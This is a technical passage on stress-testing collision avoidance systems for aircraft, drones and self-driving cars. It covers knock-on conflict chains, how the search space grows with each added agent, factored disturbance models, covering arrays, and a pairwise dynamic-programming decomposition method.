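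None of the six methods led to a near mid-air collision with two aircraft, but all six did with more. Adding up the costs over all intruders performed worst, and with more than three aircraft it did worse than choosing turns at random. A simple priority rule, in which only one aircraft of a pair may turn, did best with three to five aircraft but got worse quickly beyond five. With more than six, minimising the worst cost over all intruders, with closer intruders weighted more heavily, did best.

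Roux and colleagues attribute the summing rule to the official ACAS Xu specification, but Katz and colleagues say ACAS X chooses the action with the least bad worst case. They may be describing different versions. The choice of rule matters for safety because the worst-case rule did much better in this experiment.

The results show that avoiding every failure with two aircraft does not guarantee the same with larger groups. They don't show how many of the failures were knock-on conflicts, because all the aircraft were heading for the same area and so also had direct conflicts. Starting the aircraft on converging paths also makes the encounters unusually hard, as in the Star model.

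### Stress testing the system for small drones

ACAS sXu is the version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues searched a prototype of it for failures. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. That zone has less than one six-hundredth of the volume of the standard zone for airliners, so random simulations rarely produce a failure.

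Testers can make random simulation more productive by aiming it at situations they expect to be difficult. Lipkis and colleagues point out that this suits independent verification badly, because verification is meant to find problems that nobody foresaw. Adaptive stress testing needs no such guidance. They replaced the tree search used in earlier work with deep reinforcement learning, which worked significantly better. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, changes the neural network in small steps. They varied the aircraft's dynamics and coordination, and found many failures, which they sorted into broad categories.

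Their failure event depends only on the distance between two aircraft, so a direct collision and a collision at the end of a knock-on chain would earn the same bonus. An engineer who wants to find chains specifically could adapt the search as follows.

1. Start with one pair of drones in conflict and several bystanders whose planned paths keep clear of everyone.
2. Simulate each run twice with the same disturbances, once with avoidance on and once with it off. In the second run, let colliding drones fly on, so that later encounters still take place.
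3. Count a near collision as a failure only if the same pair stays clear when avoidance is off.
4. For runs without a failure, measure the miss distance over those same pairs.

This method applies the comparison behind the domino effect parameter to a single run. It needs twice as much simulation, and it shares a weakness with the removal test for three aircraft, because a disturbance that is ordinary in one run may be implausible in the other. It also counts conflicts that arise by coincidence. To exclude them, the engineer can link two conflicts only if the first took a drone off its planned path and the drone was still off it when the second began. The length of the chain is the number of conflicts in the longest linked sequence.

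Avoidance software usually responds in a fixed way, so its manoeuvres don't lower a path's likelihood. In a crowded starting arrangement, one ordinary gust could set off a chain of ten conflicts, and that path would have almost the same likelihood as one with a single conflict. As with the three airliners, the rare part may be the starting arrangement, so the engineer should also report how often such arrangements occur in the expected traffic.

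Position errors can spread in the same way. If a fault in A's satellite receiver makes it report a position 20 metres to the right of its true one, C could move away from that false position and come too close to D. C and D are both working correctly, and A may never be in danger. Drones in a swarm are especially exposed because they hold formation by adjusting to one another's reported positions. A search can treat the error as a disturbance, with probabilities taken from the receiver's known accuracy. The failure event must cover every pair in the swarm, since a test that monitors only the faulty drone would miss a collision between two others.

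Estimating how often such failures happen takes a different kind of simulation. *D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) models drone and air taxi traffic over an urban area south of Paris, including pilots, navigation systems and equipment failures. To reach rare events, the simulation uses an interacting particle system, which copies the runs in which aircraft come close and continues from there. It estimates the probability of close encounters and can show how traffic density and airspace design affect it. This method would complement adaptive stress testing. The report also quotes the European research agenda for air traffic, which names machine-learning stress tests as a possible tool for assessing U-space.

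### Can traffic limits prevent the chains?

Knock-on chains may never matter in practice if planners keep drones far enough apart. Katz and colleagues note that most encounters today involve a single intruder. Strategic separation, the earliest layer of protection, uses flight planning and rules such as assigning eastbound aircraft to odd altitudes and westbound aircraft to even ones. The DEP formula supports this argument because it gives short chains at low density.

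*An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) shows how planners could also limit conflicts directly, by setting an acceptable conflict rate and then choosing how much traffic to allow and how to spread it over the available routes. Spreading traffic eases the busiest routes but creates new crossings, so in one of the paper's layouts spreading it only slightly works best.

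A limit on drone density is only safe if someone knows where to set it, which depends on how the avoidance software behaves in dense traffic. The critical density changes with the required separation, the look-ahead time and the method of avoidance, so a limit that is safe for one system may be too high for another. Average density can also be misleading, because drones gather around depots and landing sites, and a sudden storm or closed area can push many of them into the same space.

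Rules that reduce conflicts can also make the remaining ones harder to resolve. *Geovectoring* limits the speed, course and climb rate of drones in an area, which lowers the conflict rate. In *A Tactical Conflict Resolution Method for UAVs in Geovectored Airspace*, Giliam, Ellerbroek and colleagues report that problems arise when drones in such airspace have to make avoidance manoeuvres.

Traffic can also become denser than a system's design assumes. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS was designed for 1990s traffic densities and became prone to unnecessary alerts as densities rose.

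Traffic limits will probably make runaway chains of conflicts rare, but testing should still cover short ones. A sensible test would set traffic density at the highest level the rules allow, then let the search add delays, diversions and position errors that planners cannot rule out.

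## How the search grows with each agent, and dividing it agent by agent

Adding agents to a scene makes circular agreements and knock-on chains possible, but also harder to find. At each time step, the search picks a disturbance for every agent, so the number of possible combinations multiplies with each agent added.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses an example small enough to count by hand. A self-driving car, the system under test, has to turn left onto a two-lane road with four other cars on it. A failure is any collision between the self-driving car and another car. In each time step of 0.18 seconds, every other driver either follows a standard model of how drivers keep their speed and distance or departs from it in one of six ways.

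| Disturbance | Change in acceleration | Probability per step | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s² | 0.976 | −0.02 |
| Medium slowdown | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Major slowdown | −3 m/s² | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Medium speedup | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Major speedup | +3 m/s² | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Switch the turn signal on or off | none | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Change the intention to turn | none | 0.001 | −6.9 |

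Corso and colleagues had no driving data to fit, so they picked these probabilities by hand and made larger deviations rarer.

### Counting the combinations

If each of $n$ agents has $k$ possible disturbances, there are $k^n$ joint disturbances in one time step. The search chooses again at each step, so there are $(k^n)^T = k^{nT}$ possible paths over $T$ steps. With seven disturbances per driver, there are 7 options per step for one driver, 49 for two and $7^4 = 2{,}401$ for four.

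In the five-car scene, the collision that Corso and colleagues illustrate comes after 3.42 seconds, or 19 steps. One driver could take about $10^{16}$ different paths in that time, and four drivers could take about $10^{64}$ combinations of paths. This number grows exponentially with the number of drivers times the number of steps, so doubling the drivers enlarges the search as much as doubling the length of the encounter.

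The growth reduces the share of the possibilities that a given search budget can cover, but it doesn't in itself make a search slower. Lee and colleagues work out that the running time of their tree search is proportional to the number of iterations, the number of steps and the time the simulator needs for each step. The 2,000 iterations they ran on each two-aircraft encounter would be too few to try each of the 2,401 joint disturbances of four drivers even once in the first step. Choosing seeds instead of disturbances replaces the joint disturbance with a single number, but it leaves the number of possible outcomes as large as before.

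### Simulation time and the rarity of failures

Two other costs change with the number of agents, and both are easy to confuse with the growth in combinations.

As agents are added, the time the simulator takes per step grows far more slowly than the search. In the driving example, a vehicle without right of way checks the other vehicles one by one to judge whether it can cross the junction. If every vehicle had to check every other, the number of checks per step would grow quadratically, from 20 with five vehicles to 930 with 31. If only a few vehicles have to give way, the growth is closer to linear.

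The other is the rarity of the failure, which extra agents can raise or lower. They add pairs that could collide, but they can also slow the traffic or make the system under test wait. When Corso and colleagues drew disturbances at random from the table, 0.8 per cent of runs failed with one other car and 0.11 per cent with four. The two scenes also differed in their starting positions, so the number of cars may not have caused the drop. In the TCAS encounters of Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, a third aircraft more than tripled the near mid-air collisions with TCAS switched on.

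If a search finds fewer failures with ten drivers than with four, it may have covered less of a larger space, or failures may be rarer with ten. Running random simulations alongside the search for each number of drivers would show how rare failures are and so separate the two explanations.

To measure the growth directly, an experiment would keep the road, the starting positions, the algorithm and the number of simulations fixed, and add drivers one at a time. None of the experiments described so far does this. Roux, Perotto and Picard come closest, because they varied only the number of aircraft, but they measured how often avoidance failed in random simulations, not how much effort it takes to find a failure. The exponential growth follows from arithmetic, but these experiments do not show how much of it a good search algorithm can avoid.

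### Disturbing one or two drivers at a time

Corso and colleagues cut the problem down by letting only one of the four drivers deviate in each step. They count $4 \times 7 = 28$ joint disturbances instead of 2,401. That total includes "nobody deviates" four times, once for each driver, so there are 25 distinct ones. In general, if at most $m$ of the $n$ agents may deviate in the same step, the number of joint disturbances is

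$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j}(k-1)^j.$$

Each term counts the ways to choose $j$ agents, multiplied by the ways those agents can deviate.

| Drivers | At most one deviates | At most two | At most three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 241 | 1,105 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 61 | 1,681 | 27,601 | 282 million |
| 30 | 181 | 15,841 | 892,801 | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |

The count grows in proportion to the number of drivers if at most one deviation is allowed per step, and roughly with the square of that number if at most two are allowed.

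Corso and colleagues acknowledge that letting only one driver deviate per step makes the possible failures less complex. Drivers can still take turns, though. Two drivers can switch on misleading turn signals 0.18 seconds apart, and both signals then stay on. But a slowdown lasts only one step, so the driver has to repeat it. By alternating major slowdowns between two drivers, the search can imitate a moderate slowdown by both, but not two drivers braking hard together or four slowing down moderately. Letting two drivers deviate per step makes these cases possible, but not three drivers braking hard together.

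The restriction also becomes less realistic as the group grows. If the drivers deviate independently, two or more of the four deviate in only 0.3 per cent of steps. With 30 drivers, this happens in 16 per cent of steps, so a search that allows one deviation at a time can no longer reproduce ordinary traffic. Many of these extra deviations are harmless, for example when a car brakes after it has passed the junction, but the restriction excludes the harmful ones too.

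An engineer could instead limit the number of deviations in the whole run. Four drivers over 19 steps have 76 opportunities to deviate, which gives 103,057 runs with at most two deviations. With 30 drivers, there are about 5.8 million. A fast simulator could run all of them. If none failed, the engineer would know that no run of 19 steps from that starting position fails with two or fewer deviations, provided that nothing else in the simulator is random. An adaptive search that finds no failure cannot establish this. The guarantee covers only brief deviations, because a driver who brakes for two seconds deviates 11 times.

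### One factor per agent

Restricting the search leaves open how to score a joint disturbance. The usual assumption is that, given the current state, the agents deviate independently of one another. The disturbance model is then a product with one factor per agent:

$$p(x \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i \mid s),$$

where $x_i$ is the disturbance of agent $i$. This is a *factored* disturbance model. It goes further than the assumption in the original method, which was independence between time steps and not between agents. In practice it saves a lot of work. Four drivers need one table of seven numbers each, where a general model would need 2,401 probabilities for every state.

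With this model, the reward for each step is a sum over agents. If one driver makes a medium slowdown and the other three drive normally, the reward is −4.6 for the slowdown plus −0.02 for each of the other drivers.

The factored model makes joint disturbances easy to score but does not make failures easier to find, because whether one driver's braking causes a collision still depends on what the others are doing. This dependence comes from the simulator, so factoring the disturbance model does not remove it. Some methods for large decision problems also split the simulator's rules into separate parts for separate agents, but as Corso and colleagues point out in their survey of black-box validation, a tester cannot do this when the simulator's internal rules are unknown.

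### Comparing failures in groups of different sizes

With 30 drivers, the probability that nobody deviates in a given step is $0.976^{30}$, or about 0.48. Over 19 steps it falls to about one in a million, compared with 63 per cent for a single driver. An uneventful run therefore has a path likelihood several hundred thousand times smaller with 30 drivers than with one. A raw path likelihood of one in a million could come from a strange failure in a small group or from a run with no deviations in a large one.

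The remedy is to divide by the likelihood of normal behaviour. The score for a step becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_i(x_i \mid s)}{p_i(\text{none} \mid s)}.$$

In the relative score, an agent that behaves normally contributes zero, a medium slowdown about −4.6 and a major one about −6.9, whatever the size of the group. Suppose a failure happens whenever driver A brakes at a certain moment, whatever the other 29 do. The probability of this failure is the sum over everything the others might do, and because their probabilities add up to one, only A's factor remains. The raw path likelihood covers only the case in which all the others drive normally. The relative score comes close to the log probability of the failure, as long as the other agents have little influence on it.

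The two scores always rank runs of equal length in the same group identically, but they can disagree when one failure comes later than another. In large groups, the raw score favors early failures. With 30 drivers, each uneventful step lowers the raw log-likelihood by 0.73, so ten extra steps lower it by 7.3, more than a major slowdown does. Consider a collision after 20 steps that needs one medium slowdown, and another after 10 steps that needs a medium and a major one. The raw scores are about −19.2 and −18.8, so the earlier collision ranks higher despite needing an additional rare event. The relative scores are −4.6 and −11.5, which rank the later collision higher.

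Continuous disturbances also make it hard to compare scenarios with different numbers of aircraft. Lee and colleagues report probability densities, whose values depend on the units, such as whether turn rates are in degrees or radians. Each additional aircraft multiplies the density by more unit-dependent factors, so the densities of their two-aircraft altitude crossing and three-aircraft coordination failure do not show which is more likely. Dividing each factor by its value at the most likely disturbance would remove the units.

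### Why the search favours failures with few causes

Only agents that deviate lower the relative score. A failure caused by one medium slowdown scores −4.6, compared with −9.2 for a failure that needs two and −23 for one that needs five. Once the search has found a collision, it can improve its score by removing every deviation that the collision doesn't need. This helps engineers, because a failure with one or two causes is easier to understand and fix.

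The total improbability matters more than the number of agents. In the table, one major slowdown (−6.9) outscores two medium ones (−9.2). If the probability of a major slowdown were below about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two medium slowdowns would score higher. The ranking therefore depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which Corso and colleagues chose without data.

The score also doesn't account for how many similar failures there are. Suppose that, in a given step with 30 drivers, a major slowdown by one particular driver would cause a collision, and so would simultaneous medium slowdowns by any of 44 of the 435 possible pairs. The single slowdown has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each pair has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the search would return the single slowdown. But the 44 pairs have a combined probability of about 4.4 in 1,000, which makes them the more likely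 kind of failure. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of drivers, so this gap can widen as drivers are added.

### When agents do not act independently

The factored model underestimates the probability that several agents deviate together when their deviations share a cause. For example, a sudden cloudburst can make many drivers brake in the same second. The factored model gives four simultaneous medium slowdowns a probability of $0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$. Suppose instead that a cloudburst starts in any given step with probability 0.0001, and that each driver then slows down with probability 0.8. All four then slow down together with a probability of about 0.00004, which is about 4,000 times as high. A search that uses the factored model would score the four slowdowns at −18.4 and probably discard a failure that depends on them.

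To repair this, the engineer can add the shared cause to the model as a variable of its own:

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i \mid s, w),$$

where $w$ is the weather, or any other influence that reaches several agents. Once $w$ is fixed, the agents are independent again. The search chooses $w$ as an extra disturbance and pays for it once. In the example the cloudburst costs −9.2 and the four slowdowns only −0.9 between them, for a total of −10.1. Some simulators already contain such a variable, because Lee and colleagues mention the strength and direction of the wind among possible disturbances, and a single gust can push every aircraft in the area.

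A shared cause with two values only doubles the number of options, from 25 to 50 if one driver may deviate at a time. However, the engineer has to redefine normal behaviour for each value. During the cloudburst, slowing down is normal and continuing at full speed is the deviation. If the search counted every slowdown as a deviation, only one driver at a time could react to the rain.

Traffic lights, navigation services and radio messages need the same treatment. If a faulty signal shows green in two directions, two streams of cars enter the junction at once. The model should penalize this as one signal fault, not as dozens of drivers each ignoring a red light.

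Drivers who react to one another are often an easier case, because the factor $p_i(x_i \mid s)$ may depend on the state, which includes the speeds and positions of the other cars. If the car in front brakes in one step, the model can make the driver behind more likely to brake in the next. A step lasts only 0.18 seconds, so most human reactions take longer than one step, and a factored model can represent them. The probabilities in the table, however, are the same in every state, so only the underlying driving model responds to the car ahead.

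If two agents decide together within one step, the engineer can use conditional factors. For two drivers, $p(x_1, x_2 \mid s) = p_1(x_1 \mid s)\,p_2(x_2 \mid s, x_1)$ is always exact. With more agents, each factor could depend on all the agents before it, and the tables would soon be as large as those of the general model. Letting each driver depend only on the nearest one or two is usually more practical.

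The same problem arises over time. In the table, a driver who is braking is no more likely to brake in the next step than any other driver. Losing 2.7 metres per second through five major slowdowns therefore has a total log-probability of −34, compared with −6.9 for switching on a turn signal and leaving it on. This may be one reason why the five-car collision that Corso and colleagues illustrate begins with a misleading signal. If the model stored an intention to brake in the state, as it already does for the intention to turn, it would apply the penalty for that decision only once.

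### How many agents does a failure need?

Restricting the search to a few deviating agents is safe only if most failures have few causes. In *combinatorial testing*, software testers have similarly assumed for decades that a failure depends on at most $t$ of a program's inputs. They run a set of tests, called a *covering array*, that covers every combination of values for every group of $t$ inputs.

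One test covers many combinations at once, which keeps the number of tests small. For example, a test of 20 inputs covers 190 pairs. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, state that the number of tests needed to cover every group of $t$ inputs grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, for $n$ inputs with $v$ values each. The number of tests therefore grows logarithmically with the number of inputs, not exponentially. With five values per input, covering every group of four takes 3,019 tests for 20 inputs and 3,749 for 30, only 24 per cent more. Raising $t$ adds far more tests, since covering every group of three among the 20 inputs takes only 444.

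In a single time step of the driving example, each driver is an input with seven values. Covering every combination of values for every group of three among 30 drivers takes at least $7^3 = 343$ tests. The arrays that Kuhn and colleagues describe are several times larger than this minimum, which suggests 1,200 tests or more. Testing every case in which at most three drivers deviate and the others drive normally takes 892,801 tests.

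However, about 26 of the 30 drivers deviate at once in each of the 1,200 tests. Such a scene is extremely unlikely, and an early collision between two cars can end the run before another combination has had any effect. A covering array is therefore better for finding combinations that can cause trouble than for estimating how likely that trouble is.

Studies of faults in ordinary software support a small $t$. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects several data sets. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a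 NASA data system, a single condition triggered 67 per cent of the failures, and three or fewer conditions triggered 98 per cent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, still holds that nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in June 2024, adds that covering combinations of up to six factors does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs is risky, since *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (the NIST guide, not the 2008 article of the same title) estimates that it misses 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more.

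One of the tested programs was a module of TCAS with 12 inputs. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 versions of it with deliberately planted faults. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker report that testing all pairs of input values exposed 53 per cent of the faults, and testing combinations of up to five exposed all of them. This is the software evidence closest to aircraft encounters, but the 12 inputs describe one calculation inside one aircraft's software, not 12 aircraft. The planted faults also may not resemble those that real programmers make.

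A small $t$ may not be enough for interacting agents. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and every failure that adaptive stress testing looks for is a sequence. If each driver's action in each step counts as a separate input, one long braking manoeuvre involves five or ten inputs. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, found that more factors interact in triggering "Mandelbugs", faults that appear only under complicated conditions such as particular timing. Encounters between agents probably resemble those faults more than they resemble a wrong setting in a medical device.

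Engineers can lower $t$ by choosing larger units. If each input is a whole manoeuvre, such as "brakes hard as the car ahead starts to turn", then two interacting drivers make two inputs. Researchers test driving software in roughly this way. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes studies that cover combinations of scenario parameters, including one that covers groups of three in lane-change scenarios. The tool in *ComOpT* (2021) generates abstract scenarios that cover as many combinations of conditions as possible, fills in concrete roads and vehicles, and then adds a new agent where it might cause a collision. It found dangerous driving patterns in Apollo 6, an open-source driving system, and cases in which Apollo could not make a simple right turn.

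*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines covering arrays for the discrete choices in a scenario with a search over the continuous ones. With many agents, a covering array could supply the starting arrangements, such as each agent's lane and whether it intends to turn, and adaptive stress testing could then search for disturbances within each arrangement.

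A failure can involve many more agents than have to deviate, as in knock-on chains and circular agreements. A search that disturbs one agent at a time could find such failures if it started from the right arrangement. A traffic jam that forms only when dozens of drivers each brake slightly is an exception, because a small group of them could not cause it.

Engineers can measure $t$ for their own system with a variant of the removal test. Instead of deleting an agent, they reset its disturbances to normal throughout the failing run, and they keep the reset if the failure persists. Once no more agents can be reset without preventing the failure, the agents that still deviate are the ones needed to cause it.

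Adaptive stress testing already favours failures with few causes, so measuring $t$ on the failures it finds would make $t$ look small whether or not it is. Failures from random simulation avoid this bias, but collecting 100 of them in the five-car scene, where 0.11 per cent of runs fail, would take about 90,000 runs.

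## Splitting a scene into pairs and recombining the results

Letting one driver deviate at a time cuts the joint disturbances in the five-car scene from 2,401 to 28, but an engineer still has to find out which of them lead towards a collision. Corso and colleagues worked this out for the tested car and one other driver at a time, then combined the answers. Adaptive stress testing returns the most likely failure, whereas their method tries to generate many failures, each as often as it would occur among real ones.

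### The probability of failure from each state

Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in a failure, if disturbances occur with their natural probabilities. It satisfies

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely in } s \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. The last line averages the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, and that nothing else is random.

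*Dynamic programming* solves this equation by filling in a table of states, working backwards from the failures. It first computes values for states one step before a collision, then for states two steps before, and so on. Because it starts from collisions, it doesn't have to find them by chance, as a forward simulation does.

With $v$ known, Corso and colleagues choose disturbances with the probabilities

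$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

In an invented example, a driver has three options:

| Disturbance | Natural probability | $v(s')$ | Product | Probability under $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 20% |
| Slow down | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00100 | 20% |
| Speed up | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00300 | 60% |

The products add up to $v(s) = 0.00497$. Speeding up has a natural probability of 1 in 100, but it accounts for 60 per cent of the failures from this state, so $\pi$ gives it a probability of 60 per cent.

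The same holds for whole runs. Take a run that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Under $\pi$ its probability is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\frac{v(s_t)}{v(s_{t-1})} = \frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_0)} \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

Every value of $v$ between the first and the last appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. If the run ends in a failure, $v(s_N) = 1$, and what remains is the run's natural probability divided by $v(s_0)$, the total probability of failure from the start. This equals the probability of the run given that a failure happens. If the run ends safely, $v(s_N) = 0$, so $\pi$ never produces it.

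Sampling this way addresses a weakness of searching for the single most likely failure. In the 30-driver example, that search returns one major slowdown, even though 44 pairs of medium slowdowns are together more likely. The policy $\pi$ would return one of those pairs about 81 per cent of the time.

### Why the method needs to split the scene

Corso and colleagues describe each car by its position (15 values), speed (15 values), lane (two values) and whether its turn signal is on. That makes 900 states per car, and the number of states for the whole scene is the product of the numbers for each car. The table below gives the number of simulator steps needed to run every combination of state and disturbance once, with at most one driver deviating per step.

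| Cars, including the tested one | States | Simulator steps | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810,000 | 5.7 million | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 729 million | 9.5 billion | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 470 years |

The grid is coarse even for two cars. If the 15 speeds run from zero to the drivers' desired 29 metres per second, they are about 2 metres per second apart, while a medium slowdown changes a car's speed by only 0.27 metres per second in a step. The calculation has to interpolate between grid points, which blurs the effect of small disturbances.

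Dynamic programming also needs a simulator that can start from any state and a tested system whose whole state is visible. The ACAS X prototype did not expose its internal state, so a table of this kind would not have worked for it without changes. Corso and colleagues tested a simple rule-based driver, which has no hidden state.

### Combining the pairs

For the five-car scene, Corso and colleagues solved four two-car problems, each with the tested car and one of the other drivers. This gives four failure probabilities $v_1, \dots, v_4$. They then estimate the failure probability of the full scene as

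$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\, v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s^{(i)}),$$

where $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes the tested car and driver $i$. A small neural network sets the weights $w_0, \dots, w_4$ afresh in every state, so that a driver close to the junction can count for more than one far away. A second small network, $v_{\text{base}}$, sees all five cars and learns its own estimate from scratch. It serves as the correction for interactions that the pairs leave out.

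Both networks learn from simulations of the full scene, in a loop:

1. Simulate a batch of runs, choosing disturbances with $\pi$ but with the current estimate $\tilde v$ in place of the unknown $v$.
2. Give every visited state a target value. If its run ended safely, the target is zero. If the run failed, the target is the product of $p(x \mid s)/\pi(x \mid s)$ over the remaining steps.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the squared difference between $\tilde v$ and the targets.

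The product in step 2 compensates for the steering. If $\pi$ makes a disturbance occur at ten times its natural rate, each failure that follows counts a tenth as much, and the targets average out to the true failure probability. As the estimate improves, more runs fail, so the networks have more failures to learn from.

### The two experiments

Both experiments use the left turn onto the two-lane road. Corso and colleagues compared their method with three baselines: plain Monte Carlo sampling, uniform importance sampling and the cross-entropy method. Uniform importance sampling makes every disturbance equally likely. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts probability towards the disturbances that came closest to causing failures.

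| Method | Failure rate, two cars | Log-likelihood, two cars | Failure rate, five cars | Log-likelihood, five cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | −0.311 | 0.0011 | −0.437 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 | 0.033 | −7.374 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | −0.452 | 0.0027 | −0.436 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 | −0.656 | 0.222 (with the pairs recombined) | −0.947 |

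With five cars, the method's runs end in failure about 200 times as often as Monte Carlo runs and 80 times as often as cross-entropy runs. Compared with uniform sampling, they fail only 3 times as often with two cars and 7 times as often with five. The increase of one to two orders of magnitude that Corso and colleagues claim over the importance sampling baselines therefore holds for the cross-entropy method but not for uniform sampling. However, the failures that uniform sampling finds are very unlikely and include many rare disturbances that may not be needed to cause the collision.

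The results also show how far the estimates are from exact. With the true $v$, every run from a state where a failure is possible would end in one, not 17 or 22 per cent of them, though some starting positions in the two-car experiment may allow no collision. The log-likelihoods should then match those of the Monte Carlo failures, which are by definition a fair sample of real failures, but they are lower in both experiments. The published log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step, at least for two cars, because a uniform choice among the seven disturbances averages −5.27. If so, a two-car collision from these runs is, after ten steps, about 30 times less likely than a typical Monte Carlo one.

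In the two-car failure that Corso and colleagues illustrate, the other driver accelerates early. The tested car does not predict this and calculates that it has time to cross, and the cars collide after 1.8 seconds.

In the five-car scene, the tested car normally gives way to all four others and completes its turn after they have passed, about seven seconds into the run. In the failure the method finds, the last car from the left signals a turn but drives straight on. The tested car relies on signals to judge who will turn, so it starts its own turn too early and the two collide. The other three cars affect when the gap opens, but only one driver deviates, and the two-car table for that driver already contains this kind of failure. The example therefore shows that the method can find a two-car failure in a busier scene, but not that it can find a failure that needs three cars.

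The failure rates also don't count the simulation used to build the tables and for training. Four two-car tables need about 23 million simulator steps. If an uneventful run lasts 39 steps, Monte Carlo sampling would find about 640 collisions in the same number of steps, though each step would be slower with five cars. The tables are therefore worth building when an engineer wants thousands of failures, or when failures are much rarer than 1 in 1,000, as they usually are for a system close to release.

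### A collision that no pair contains

Suppose the tested car drives with car A ahead and car B behind. In the first second, A brakes hard with probability 0.2. In the next second, B fails to slow down with probability 0.2. If only A brakes, the tested car brakes too and stops in time. If only B fails to slow down, the tested car pulls away along the free road ahead. If both happen, the tested car cannot avoid a collision.

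The tested car never collides when it is alone with A or alone with B, so both two-car tables contain only zeros. In the full scene the failure probability is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and it rises to 0.2 once A brakes. The circular agreement between three airliners has the same structure.

Weighting the pairs differently cannot fix this. The weights are positive and add up to one, so $\tilde v$ is an average and can never exceed its largest component. Only $v_{\text{base}}$ can add the missing 0.04, which it has to learn from full-scene runs that fail.

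That is easy here, since about 40 of every 1,000 ordinary runs end in the collision. If both events had a probability of 0.001, the collision would happen once in a million runs. A training set of 100,000 runs would probably contain no collisions, so every target would be zero and the network would learn the same thing as in a perfectly safe scene. It might even steer badly, because $\pi$ depends on the ratios between failure probabilities. Estimates of 0.000001 and 0.0001 would give almost the same squared error, but $\pi$ would favour the second by a factor of 100.

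The problem gets worse when the scene also contains an ordinary two-car failure. Suppose traffic brings the tested car between A and B with probability 0.01, and the true failure probability there is 0.04. Also with probability 0.01, a fourth car sets off a two-car conflict with a failure probability of 0.1, and no other failures are possible. The exact policy would send 29 per cent of runs into the squeeze between A and B. If the combined estimate at first gives the squeeze a failure probability of 0.0001 and the two-car conflict its correct 0.1, the policy sends only 0.1 per cent of runs into the squeeze. The policy has no useful guidance there, so the squeeze collision appears about once in 25,000 runs, compared with about once in 2,500 under Monte Carlo sampling. The method would report a high failure rate throughout, but almost all of the failures would be collisions that a two-car test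 would have found.

Robotics researchers use the term *leaky corner* for states in which each pair of agents could still stay apart, but no action keeps all the pairs apart at once (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*). Finding these states without redoing the analysis for all agents together remains an open problem, so the two-car tables don't show where they are wrong.

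Several changes would make the correction more likely to learn such cases:

- The engineer can draw half of the training runs with natural probabilities, which guarantees at least half of Monte Carlo's chance of finding any given failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tried a similar mixture on a simulated pendulum and found no benefit, but the pendulum has no second agent to hide a failure.
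- Training runs can start with two or more cars already close to the tested one. Choi and colleagues estimate the distance within which agents' constraints can conflict, so that their robots learn to stay out of that range. A tester could use the same estimate to choose starting positions inside it.
- The engineer can solve three-car scenes. By the count above, a three-car table takes hours, not centuries, though four other drivers form six such scenes and 30 form 435. A table for the tested car, A and B would contain the 0.04.

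### Does the learned correction help?

Corso and colleagues compare the complete method with baselines that use neither the tables nor the networks, so their results do not show how much the correction contributes. The two-car tables with fixed, equal weights might have done nearly as well. The abstract of Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2021), reports that decomposition did better than learning from scratch, which supports using the tables but isn't evidence for the correction.

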